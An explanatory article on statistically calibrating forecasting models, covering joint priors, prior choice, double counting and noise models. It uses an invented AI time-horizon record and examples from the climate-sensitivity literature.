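# Calibrating the joint uncertainty of forecasting models against historical records

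## What it means to calibrate a forecasting model on the past

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns parameters and inputs into a predicted path. The inputs are quantities the forecaster supplies, such as the computing power companies will use to train AI systems. The parameters are numbers in the equations that nobody knows exactly, such as how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes, one parameter is how much more computing power it takes to automate all research tasks than to automate 20 percent of them. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 as the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, but other settings give different dates.

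Calibrating a model means finding which parameter values are consistent with past observations and how probable each one is. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, define calibration as estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from observational data, and list model fitting, tuning and "inverse problem" as other names for it. The practice developed in statistics and climate science at about the same time. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a statistical framework for calibrating computer simulations in 2001, and Kersting and Kohler (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models*, describe several later methods as similar to it. In climate science, Chris Forest and colleagues used temperature records in 2002 to jointly constrain three uncertain properties of the climate. AI forecasting lags behind, and Sarma,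 Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call for its influential models to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, including systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes.

Calibration also has a second, separate meaning. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Sarma and colleagues use the word in this sense when they complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Coverage is a less confusing name for this property. A forecasting model can fit its historical record closely and still have poor coverage, with 90 percent ranges that contain the true value only half the time.

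### Time horizon, effective compute and an invented record

Forecasts of AI progress often use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system takes, and the system usually finishes much faster than the human. A system's chance of success can also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

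Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If new methods reach the old level of capability with a tenth of the computation, the same hardware provides ten times the effective compute. The efficiency gain is the poorly known factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

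A small invented record makes the methods easier to follow. It consists of 24 quarterly observations of the best AI system's time horizon, expressed as the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, so a rise of 1 means a doubling. The observations scatter around a trend line that starts at 0 (one minute) and rises by two doublings a year, reaching 11.5 (about 48 hours) at the last observation. This trend is somewhat faster than the real one from 2019 to 2025, for which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months.

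### Why a list of ranges is not enough

Suppose a forecaster explains the invented record by effective compute. Training compute grows by about two doublings a year, close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, quote for notable AI systems. Efficiency grows by *s* doublings a year, and each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by *r* doublings. Because effective compute is a product, its doublings add up:

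growth of the horizon = *r* × (2 + *s*)

The forecaster doesn't know *r* or *s*. The table shows two possible values for each and what every combination implies for the past, and for a future in which training compute stops growing but efficiency keeps improving at its past rate.

| Efficiency doublings a year (*s*) | Horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute (*r*) | Past growth of the horizon, doublings a year | Growth if training compute stops growing |
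|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

Slow efficiency growth with high returns and fast efficiency growth with low returns both reproduce the past exactly. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, because only the product *r* × (2 + *s*) is identifiable from the record, not the two parameters individually. The choice between them doesn't affect the forecast as long as training compute continues its past trend. Once that trend ends, the horizon quadruples in three years under one combination and grows twelvefold under the other.

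The other two rows show the problem with reporting separate ranges. A forecaster who reports only that *s* lies between 1 and 3 and *r* between 0.4 and 0.67 lets the reader pair any *s* with any *r* in those ranges. Half of those pairings contradict the record, and they widen the forecast from 0.67–1.2 doublings a year to 0.4–2.

The forecaster needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of parameter values. Here it would give one half to each of the two combinations that fit and zero to the rest. A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one parameter alone, regardless of the others. Here *s* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.67. A joint distribution with one quarter on every row has the same marginals, so the forecaster can't tell from the marginals which combinations fail to fit the past. The two joint distributions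 differ in their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. The correlation is −1 when only the fitting combinations remain and 0 when all four are equally probable.

Real parameters behave in much the same way. Goodwin and Cael (2021), in *Bayesian estimation of Earth's climate sensitivity and transient climate response*, ran a simple climate model many times, varying 25 uncertain parameters independently. Two of these describe feedbacks, which are processes by which warming causes further warming or damps it. One is for fast feedbacks, such as changes in water vapour and clouds, and the other is for slow feedbacks that take decades. Goodwin and Cael then kept the runs that agreed with observed surface temperatures, ocean heat and carbon uptake. When the two feedbacks are plotted against each other, these runs lie close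 to a straight line (R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit), in two clusters. In one cluster the fast feedbacks amplify warming weakly and the slow ones amplify it strongly, while in the other the fast feedbacks amplify it very strongly and the slow ones damp it.

Both clusters are consistent with the observed past, and they hardly differ over 20 years. On that timescale, the 90 percent range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 1.6 to 2.5 °C. Over 140 years, it widens to 1.4 to 6.4 °C because the slow feedbacks have had time to act.

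A strong correlation between two parameters is also useful, because evidence about one helps constrain the other. When Goodwin and Cael took a narrower estimate of the slow feedbacks from other research, the range for the fast feedbacks shrank too, and the 66 percent range for warming over 140 years narrowed from 1.6–4.2 °C to 2.0–2.8 °C.

### Bayes' rule, with one update by hand

The table of combinations was all or nothing: a row matched the past or it didn't. Real observations scatter, so a parameter value that misses them slightly is less probable without being impossible. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Write θ for the parameters (a single number or a whole combination) and *y* for the historical record:

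p(θ | *y*) = p(*y* | θ) × p(θ) / p(*y*)

The prior, p(θ), is the forecaster's belief about the parameters θ before using the record *y*. The likelihood, p(*y* | θ), where the bar means "given", is the probability of the record if θ were the true parameter values. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(*y*), which only makes the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, p(θ | *y*), the forecaster's belief after using the record.

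For example, a forecaster might consider three growth rates for the time horizon: one, two or three doublings a year. From general knowledge, the forecaster gives them prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The forecaster then makes a single observation, that the horizon rose by 2.5 doublings over one year. If such observations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the true rate, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the likelihood of each candidate rate is proportional to exp(−*m*²/2), where *m* is the distance between the candidate and the observation.

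| Candidate rate | Prior | Distance from 2.5 | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.176 | 0.247 |

The products add up to 0.715, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of the slowest rate has fallen by more than half. The other two rates are equally far from the observation, so the odds between them depend only on the prior and remain 5 to 2. Wilkinson and Lanyon consider the need to specify a prior the biggest drawback of the Bayesian approach, because the posterior is often sensitive to it, but they also see the prior as a way to include expert knowledge.

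Each additional observation adds another likelihood to multiply. Goodwin and Cael calculated a bell-curve likelihood for each of 12 observed quantities and multiplied them together. This is correct only if the deviations are independent. If a lucky year also raises the next year's figure, multiplying the two years' likelihoods counts some of the same evidence twice.

A forecast uses the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each future outcome, averaged over all parameter values weighted by their posterior probability. Over three years, the candidate rates would multiply the horizon by 8, 64 or 512, with probabilities 0.136, 0.617 and 0.247. The average of these multiples is about 167, well above the 64 given by the most probable rate, because the fastest rate contributes so much. Future scatter widens the distribution further.

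### What an observation is made of

The standard deviation of one doubling came out of nowhere, and a calibration depends heavily on such numbers. To choose them sensibly the forecaster has to ask why observations miss the predicted path at all. There are several reasons, which gives the equation:

observation = forced response + unforced variability + structural error + measurement error

Statisticians usually write a shorter version with three terms: the simulator's output at its best-fitting parameters, the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and measurement error. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) sets out this form, which goes back to Kennedy and O'Hagan. Calibrating against a historical record also requires a term for real fluctuation, because history happened only once and nobody can average over repetitions.

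The forced response is the part of the record that the forecasting model explains with its inputs and parameters. For global temperature, this is the warming due to greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and changes in sunlight. For AI capability, it could be the increase in time horizon due to growing effective compute.

Unforced variability is real fluctuation that the modelled causes do not explain. For example, the tropical Pacific irregularly warms (El Niño) and cools, and global temperature rises and falls with it. In AI, the counterpart would be the chance timing of discoveries and releases, or a training run that turns out unusually well.

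Structural error is the mismatch that remains even at the best parameter values, because the equations have the wrong form. A climate model with one constant sensitivity has structural error if feedbacks change over the decades. In AI forecasting, a likely source is effective compute, which is usually defined with a single efficiency multiplier that holds at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it, and found the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. A forecasting model with a fixed multiplier would therefore attribute to the passage of time some gains that partly come from using more computation. It would also go wrong in the first table's scenario, where training compute stops growing. The size of the effect at today's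 scale is much less certain, because the experiments were tiny. Epoch AI points out that applying the result to modern systems means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of computation.

Measurement error is the difference between the recorded value and the true value at that time. Old temperature records have gaps where nobody took readings, and Goodwin and Cael found that filling them statistically raised the estimated climate sensitivity. Without the filling, their two clusters of feedbacks also merged into one broad cluster. For AI capability, much of the error is in the human task times, which METR treats as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, let them vary, which widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent and changed doubling times by less than 10 percent. If all human times were off in the same direction by as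 much as individual people differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. This would not change the estimated growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor only moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale.

Errors that change over time are worse because they change the trend's slope. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier ones by less. In the invented record, an error that grew steadily from zero to 20 percent would change the slope only from 2 to about 1.94 doublings a year. Larger recent errors are quite possible, though. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant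 to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A forecast of the true time horizon also has to distinguish real fluctuation from measurement error, because it should include future fluctuation but not future measurement error. Better tests would reduce the measurement error without changing the unforced variability.

The record contains only the sum of the four terms, which makes them hard to separate. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) notes that structural error is often hard to tell from a bias in the observations. Wilkinson and Lanyon point out more generally that for any parameter value, some curve of structural error makes the fit perfect. Leaving structural error out often produces overconfident or physically implausible estimates. The forecaster therefore has to state in advance how large each term is likely to be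 and how it behaves over time, and the likelihood depends directly on these assumptions. In the update done by hand, reducing the assumed scatter from one doubling to half a doubling means that the same single observation cuts the probability of the slowest growth rate to 0.8 percent instead of 13.6 percent.

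## Choosing the parameters and their joint prior

A forecaster has to decide which parameters to treat as uncertain before choosing a prior for them. Fixing a parameter amounts to giving it a prior with all the probability on one value, which no historical record can change. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI progress after AI systems have taken over all AI research. It draws four parameters at random and fixes others. One of the fixed parameters is the share of recent AI progress that came from better software, which it sets at one half, so ten years' worth of software progress counts as five years of AI progress. With a share of one third, it would count as 3.3 years.

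Fixing a parameter does little harm if its value is well known, or if varying it across its plausible range hardly changes the forecast or the fit. Otherwise, fixing it makes the posterior too narrow. When experts disagree about whether a parameter matters, Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, suggest including it and letting each expert express their view through the prior. For example, climate feedbacks may have a different strength in a cold climate, which would affect estimates of them from the last ice age. An expert who thinks this difference is irrelevant can give its parameter a prior concentrated tightly around zero.

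Inputs can be uncertain too. Goodwin and Cael varied 25 parameters, 13 of which describe how strongly influences such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanoes heated or cooled the planet in the past.

### Ranges and shapes

Parameter ranges usually come from expert judgement or from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. Forethought used both. One of its parameters is how much faster software progress becomes once AI systems do all the research. Five researchers' direct estimates imply roughly a tenfold speed-up, while their estimates for separate sources of speed-up imply 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Forethought deliberately estimated low, choosing a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

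Forethought based its estimate of the returns to research, meaning how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, on past progress in computer vision, where the figure was about 1.4. It raised this to 4 to include kinds of improvement that the vision data leave out, then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because computing power would stay fixed and easy discoveries would run out. The final range, 0.4 to 3.6, is a factor of three either side of 1.2, and most of that width reflects judgement about the adjustments. The semi-informative priors that some forecasters use for the arrival of AGI also rest on reference classes.

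When several experts give different priors, Marvel and Webb recommend starting with equal weights and then reweighting each expert by the average likelihood of the evidence under that expert's prior. The average likelihood would be 0.715 for the forecaster who did the update by hand. It would be 0.336 for a second expert who gave the slowest of the three growth rates a probability of 98 percent and the others 1 percent each. The forecaster's posterior would then get 68 percent of the weight and the second expert's 32 percent.

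The modeller must also choose how to distribute probability across each parameter's range. A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. A triangular distribution has a density that rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to every doubling within the range. With a lognormal distribution, the parameter's logarithm follows a bell curve. The table applies each distribution to Forethought's speed-up.

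| Shape | Median | Chance below 4 | Chance above 16 | Chance above 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 to 32 | 17 | 7% | 53% | 0 |
| Triangular, peak at 8 | 13 | 2% | 36% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 2 to 32 (Forethought's choice) | 8 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Lognormal, 90% between 2 and 32 | 8 | 21% | 21% | 5% |

The triangular distribution is easy to misuse. Someone who enters 8 as the most likely value gets a median of 13, because the upper side is four times as long as the lower. The logarithmic shapes suit parameters that are uncertain by a factor, but their means can be well above their medians. A lognormal with 80 percent of its probability between twofold and fiftyfold, the range quoted earlier for yearly efficiency gains, has a median of 10 and a mean of 22.

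Hard limits on a parameter need a good reason, because a value with zero prior probability keeps zero probability however well it fits the record. The lognormal has no upper limit.

### A flat prior is not neutral

A flat prior meant to express ignorance can imply very different forecasts depending on how the parameter is defined. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI capability doubles every 2 to 24 months. A flat prior on the doubling time has a median of 13 months. The same range is 0.5 to 6 doublings a year, and a flat prior on that growth rate has a median of 3.25 doublings a year, or a doubling time of about 3.7 months. The chance that doubling takes more than a year is 55 percent under the first prior and 9 percent under the second.

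The two priors differ because equal steps in doubling time produce unequal steps in the growth rate. Going from 24 months to 23 barely changes the growth rate, while going from 3 months to 2 adds two doublings a year. If *T* is the doubling time in months and *g* = 12/*T* is the growth rate in doublings per year, a flat density in *T* becomes a density in *g* proportional to 1/*g*², which is 144 times as high at the slow end of the range as at the fast end. A log-uniform prior on *T* is also log-uniform on *g*, with a median doubling time of 6.9 months, but it is still a substantive assumption because it makes 2 to 4 months exactly as likely as 12 to 24.

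Data reduce the disagreement, but slowly if they are noisy. After one observation of 2.5 doublings in a year, with a standard deviation of one, the median doubling time is 4.7 months under the flat prior on growth and 8.0 months under the flat prior on doubling time. If a longer record brought the standard deviation down to 0.1, the two medians would be nearly identical.

### The dispute over climate sensitivity

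Climate scientists have argued about this problem for two decades. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, equals the extra heating from that doubling divided by a feedback parameter, which measures how much more energy the Earth loses to space per degree of warming. Sensitivity and feedback are therefore inversely proportional. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) showed that estimates of sensitivity depend critically on the investigator's prior, including which quantity is given a flat prior. *Correction to: "Constraining climate forecasts"* (Frame and colleagues, 2014) fixed errors in the likelihoods, which raised the upper end of the 90 percent range under a flat prior on sensitivity from 11.6 to 14.5 °C but did not change the main conclusion.

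Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, compared three priors on the same record of historical warming:

| Prior | Median sensitivity | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in sensitivity, up to 10 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.2–6.3 °C |
| Flat in feedback | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.1 °C |
| Half-Cauchy in sensitivity | 2.0 °C | 1.1–5.0 °C |

The half-Cauchy is a one-sided distribution with a long tail. Here it gives a 50 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 5 °C. The reciprocal of sensitivity has a distribution of the same shape, so the prior rules out neither high sensitivity nor strong feedback.

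Frame and colleagues proposed to choose the prior by the purpose of the forecast, making it flat in the quantity being forecast. James Annan's blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) objects that this rule is self-contradictory. If a measurement gives *X* = 2 ± 0.5, a prior flat in *X* gives a 2.3 percent chance that *X* exceeds 3, while a prior flat in *X*⁴ gives a 7.8 percent chance that *X*⁴ exceeds 81. For a positive quantity these are the same event, so the rule assigns it two different probabilities.

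Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, prefers an objective prior, meaning one calculated by formula from the statistical model of the data. The best-known example, the Jeffreys prior, gives higher density to parameter values where a small change in the parameter would shift the expected data more, relative to their scatter. Reference priors, a related family, are designed to let the data influence the posterior as much as possible. In the growth example, where the scatter is the same at every growth rate, the Jeffreys prior is flat in the growth rate. Converting it to doubling time *T* gives a density proportional to 1/*T*², so the posterior is the same whichever quantity the forecaster starts from.

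Lewis wants ranges with good coverage, and tested an objective prior on Frame and colleagues' data. The results closely matched those from a method that uses no prior, while a flat prior on sensitivity raised the median by almost half and nearly tripled the upper limit. *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence* (Lewis and Grünwald, 2017) found similar agreement between objective Bayesian and non-Bayesian ranges.

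Annan and Hargreaves defend openly informative priors, which state what the forecaster believes. They object that a Jeffreys prior gives no probability to possibilities about which the observations are uninformative. Lewis's prior for Frame and colleagues' data falls below a hundredth of its peak by a climate sensitivity of 5 °C. He accepts that most climate scientists would find it ridiculous as a belief, but argues that its shape describes how informative the data are. This is also a weakness for a forecaster, because redesigning the tests of AI systems could change the prior on AI progress even if AI progress itself had not changed.

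Marvel and Webb also favor informative priors and would collect them from experts. A commenter in *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise asks whether anyone considers a sensitivity of 10 to 20 °C plausible before seeing the results. Anyone who doesn't should give that range less probability than 0 to 10 °C.

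Another option is to use a set of priors instead of one. *Robust Bayesian uncertainty analysis of climate system properties* (2007) updates such a set and reports the highest and lowest resulting probabilities that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C.

The dispute matters less when evidence is plentiful. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined the physics of feedbacks with historical and ancient climate records. *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (Lewis, 2025) reports that a Jeffreys prior, together with corrections to the assessment's likelihoods, moved its 90 percent range for climate sensitivity only from 2.3–4.7 to 2.3–5.05 °C. Lewis's own much lower range, 1.55–3.2 °C, came from changing the input data. AI forecasters have short records, so their priors matter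 more. An informative prior, reported alongside the results from a few alternatives, suits them better than a formula that ignores existing knowledge.

### Parameters that depend on each other

A joint prior must also specify how the parameters depend on each other. The simplest choice is to assume independence, but independence, like flatness, depends on how the forecaster writes the model. Forethought draws the returns to research, *r*, independently of *p*, which measures how much progress speeds up when parallel labour is added. A more basic parameter, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *r* = *p*/β. Drawing *r* and *p* independently therefore makes *p* and β dependent, with a correlation of 0.53 between their logarithms. Forethought defends this because its best evidence is about *r*, so if *p* is high, β must also be high to keep *r* consistent with that evidence.

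Researchers can also introduce dependence between parameters without noticing. Some climate researchers estimated sensitivity by drawing a temperature change and a heating at random from separate distributions and dividing the temperature change by the heating. Annan and Hargreaves worked out which prior would produce the same answers, and found that it associated high sensitivity with weak heating. They doubt that anyone would choose such a prior deliberately, and say that they did not do so when they used the method in 2006.

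The clearest way to build in dependence is to model a shared cause. Growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency both depend on investment, so a forecaster can draw investment first and then derive both growth rates from it. If the cause is hard to model, the forecaster can instead use a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of parameters. If each growth rate has a standard deviation of one doubling a year, their sum, the growth rate of effective compute, has a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings a year when they are independent and 1.9 when their correlation is 0.8. The correlations in the matrix must also be compatible with one another. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

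Parameters with differently shaped priors need a copula, which links their percentiles without changing the individual priors. With a Gaussian copula, the forecaster draws two correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each to its percentile, and looks up that percentile in the corresponding parameter's prior. For Forethought's parameters, drawing the 90th percentile of both would give a speed-up of 24 and returns of 2.9. Gaussian copulas make joint extremes rare even when the correlation is high. If one underlying cause could push several parameters to extremes together, a copula with heavier tails, such as the *t* copula, is safer.

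A hierarchical prior suits parameters that are similar but not identical, such as the rates of efficiency gains in language, vision and games. It treats each field's rate as a draw from a common distribution whose mean and spread are also uncertain, so evidence about one field informs the others. Marvel and Webb used this structure to combine published estimates of how much colder the last ice age was. Their 90 percent range was 4.8 to 5.9 °C when they allowed the studies to differ, but 4.5 to 4.8 °C when they assumed that all the studies measured exactly the same thing. The second range is much narrower mostly because of that assumption.

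Both approaches occur in AI forecasting: Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model of research automation has independent priors, and the AI Futures Model has correlated ones.

### Simulating histories from the prior

Priors that look sensible one by one can imply absurd histories when combined. Forecasters can look for this problem with a prior predictive check, in which they repeatedly draw parameters from the joint prior, run the forecasting model over the historical period, and add simulated unforced variability and measurement error. The simulated histories should include surprising ones but few that general knowledge rules out.

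The invented record starts with a time horizon of one minute and ends 5.75 years later. Under the flat prior of 0.5 to 6 doublings a year, 39 percent of simulated histories end with a horizon longer than a 40-year career, even without added scatter. At 6 doublings a year, the final horizon is about 200,000 working years. We know without a benchmark that AI systems haven't been completing projects this long. The share of histories above a career is still 18 percent under the log-uniform prior, and 5 percent under the flat prior on doubling time. A forecaster could lower the upper limit on the growth rate or choose a lognormal prior that makes very fast growth rare.

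Translating parameters into familiar quantities helps when choosing their prior. Annan and Hargreaves imagine timing a stone dropped from the height of a man's head. The stopwatch reads 0.6 seconds, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. Treating that reading as a probability distribution for the true time amounts to using a flat prior, and it implies a 16 percent chance that the man is under 60 cm tall. With a prior based on the actual heights of British men, the measurement barely changes the estimate of his height, because it is far too imprecise to add much to what the experimenter already knew.

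In the ice-age example, a flat prior on how feedbacks change with temperature has a similar problem. Marvel and Webb point out that it makes an enormous change as likely as none, and that the resulting posterior gives considerable weight to an unstable climate. A prior based on published research and centred on a small change removes much of that weight.

The check on the prior has to rely only on general knowledge. A forecaster who adjusts the prior until its simulated histories resemble the actual record uses that record twice, first in setting the prior and again in the likelihood.

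### Using the same data twice

Suppose a forecaster estimates growth from one year's record as 2.5 doublings with a standard deviation of one, uses that estimate as the prior, and then updates on the same year. The standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the 90 percent range narrows from 0.9–4.1 to 1.3–3.7, exactly as if a second, independent year had given the same result, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

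Double counting is harder to spot in real cases. Forethought's prior for the returns to research comes partly from past growth in research effort and efficiency. Forethought only simulates forward from this prior, so it uses that evidence once, but someone who borrowed the prior and then calibrated on the same history would use it twice. In one version of their ice-age analysis, Marvel and Webb took the prior for the average cooling from a reconstruction by Tierney and colleagues. That reconstruction is also among the studies they combine, so it seems to be counted twice. The range in this version moved up to 5.6–6.2 °C.

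Expert judgement carries the same risk, because experts have usually seen the record. Annan noted in the discussion below *comment on frame et al* that so many climate analyses re-examine old data that it can be hard to say what the prior is. One remedy is to build the prior only from other evidence, such as earlier technologies or small-scale experiments. Another is to split the record by date, using the early part for the prior and the later part for the likelihood. If the prior can't be separated from the record, the forecaster can put all the data in the likelihood and start from a broad prior that would have seemed reasonable before the record began.

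## Separating unforced variability from the trend

With a prior in place, the forecaster needs a likelihood. The same causes could have produced a different historical record. An El Niño could have come two years earlier, or a laboratory could have found a useful training method a year later. The likelihood therefore treats the record as one draw from the many those causes could have produced. The forecasting model supplies the forced response, and a noise model describes how far and for how long histories depart from it. In *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record*, Poppick, Moyer and Stein (2016) model the temperature record as a response to all past influences on the climate plus a residual that averages zero and is correlated in time.

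### How long deviations last

Noise models differ mainly in how long a deviation persists. If the noise is independent, each observation's deviation is unrelated to the next, as with luck in a single test of an AI system.

Under autocorrelated noise, deviations fade gradually. The simplest version is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

*n*ₜ = ρ × *n*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ

Here *n*ₜ is the deviation at time *t*, *w*ₜ is an independent shock, and ρ is the autocorrelation, the share of a deviation that carries over to the next observation. With quarterly data and ρ = 0.7, a deviation of one doubling shrinks on average to 0.24 doublings after a year and 0.06 after two. Global temperature behaves roughly like this, because an unusually warm ocean gradually loses its extra heat.

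When ρ = 1, the process is a random walk, so shocks add up and the path has no tendency to return to the old trend line. If a discovery lengthens the time horizon by half a doubling and every later AI system uses it, the future path moves up by the same amount. The variances of independent shocks add, so the typical distance from the trend line grows with the square root of time. Random-walk noise of 0.5 doublings per square-root year gives a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings after one year and 1 after four.

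### The likelihood with a covariance matrix

For noise that follows a bell curve, one formula covers all these cases. Write *d* for the list of deviations, the *n* observations minus the path that the forecasting model predicts with parameters θ:

p(*y* | θ) = (2π)^(−*n*/2) × |Σ|^(−1/2) × exp(−½ × *d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *d*)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per observation. Its diagonal holds each observation's noise variance, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of observations deviates together. If the other entries are all zero, the formula becomes a product of bell curves, one per observation. The determinant |Σ| grows with the assumed noise, so a forecaster can't keep improving the fit by assuming more noise.

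If unforced variability is AR(1) with variance σ² and lag-one autocorrelation ρ, and measurement errors are independent, the covariance between observations *i* and *j* is σ² × ρ^|*i*−*j*|, plus the measurement variance when *i* = *j*. Albright, Proistosescu and Huybers (2021), in *Origins of a Relatively Tight Lower Bound on Anthropogenic Aerosol Radiative Forcing*, applied this covariance matrix to global temperatures from 1850 to 2019 to estimate how strongly aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, have cooled the planet. If the variability is a random walk, it is easier to use the changes between successive observations, which are independent.

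The off-diagonal entries affect how probable it is that neighbouring observations miss the predicted path in the same direction. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. Under one growth rate, two neighbouring observations both lie 0.5 above the predicted path, while under another, one lies 0.5 above and the other 0.5 below. If the noise is independent, these two outcomes are equally probable. With an autocorrelation of 0.7, the pair on the same side is about 16 times as probable as the pair on opposite sides. A long run of misses in one direction is therefore much weaker evidence against a growth rate when the noise is autocorrelated.

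### What the noise model does to the growth rate

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across the histories that could have happened. If the noise properties are known and the prior on growth is flat, it is also the standard deviation of the posterior. For a straight line with independent noise, Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2000), in *Statistical significance of trends and trend differences in layer-average atmospheric temperature*, give the usual formula:

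standard error of the slope = *s* / √(sum of (*t* − average *t*)²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise. The invented record has 24 quarterly observations over 5.75 years, so the square root is 8.5. With independent noise of 0.5 doublings, the standard error of the yearly growth rate is 0.06, so the record would determine growth of two doublings a year to within about 0.1.

If the noise is autocorrelated, neighbouring observations partly repeat each other. Santer and colleagues use an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be about as informative:

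effective sample size ≈ *n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, the 24 observations carry about as much information as 4 independent ones. Under the same large-sample approximation, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1.7/0.3), or about 2.4, to 0.14. The approximation is accurate only when the record is much longer than the time over which the noise stays correlated. For this short record, the full covariance matrix gives a standard error of 0.11.

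A more serious problem in practice is that the forecaster has to estimate the autocorrelation ρ, usually from the deviations around a fitted line that has already absorbed some of the slow fluctuation. The estimate therefore tends to be too low, which makes the ranges too narrow. With 24 observations and a true ρ of 0.7, the estimate averages only about 0.5, which would make the record appear to be worth 8 independent observations.

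Santer and colleagues analyzed 60 seasonal values of satellite-measured temperature in the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1993. An autocorrelation of 0.735 reduced the effective sample size to 9. Correcting for this widened the 95 percent range around the trend of −0.054 °C per decade from ±0.093 to ±0.304, so a record that had seemed to rule out all but slight warming became compatible with warming of 0.25 °C per decade. When they averaged the same data into 15 yearly values, the effective sample size was 12 and the range was ±0.219. Averaging cannot add information, so the difference shows how rough these corrections are. Santer and colleagues also cite simulations in which even the corrected test finds significant trends too often.

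If the noise is a random walk, the best estimate of the growth rate is the last observation minus the first, divided by the time between them. Its standard error is the noise per square-root year divided by the square root of the record's length, or 0.5/√5.75, about 0.21. The observations in between don't affect this estimate, so monthly data would leave the standard error at 0.21, whereas under independent noise they would reduce it from 0.06 to 0.035. Halving the random-walk error would take 23 years of data.

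The noise model also affects forecasts. The table shows the uncertainty about the horizon four years after the last observation, assuming that the best estimate of growth is two doublings a year and that the last observation lies on the trend line. These assumptions give a central forecast of about 6 working years.

| Noise model | Standard error of yearly growth | Standard deviation of the four-year forecast, in doublings | 90% range, in working years |
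|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5 doublings | 0.06 | 0.65 | 2.9–13 |
| AR(1), 0.5 doublings, ρ = 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 2.2–18 |
| Random walk, 0.5 doublings per √year | 0.21 | 1.30 | 1.4–27 |

In the random-walk forecast, four more years of shocks contribute a standard deviation of 1 doubling, and the error in the growth rate, multiplied by four, contributes 0.83. Adding the two variances gives a combined standard deviation of 1.30 doublings.

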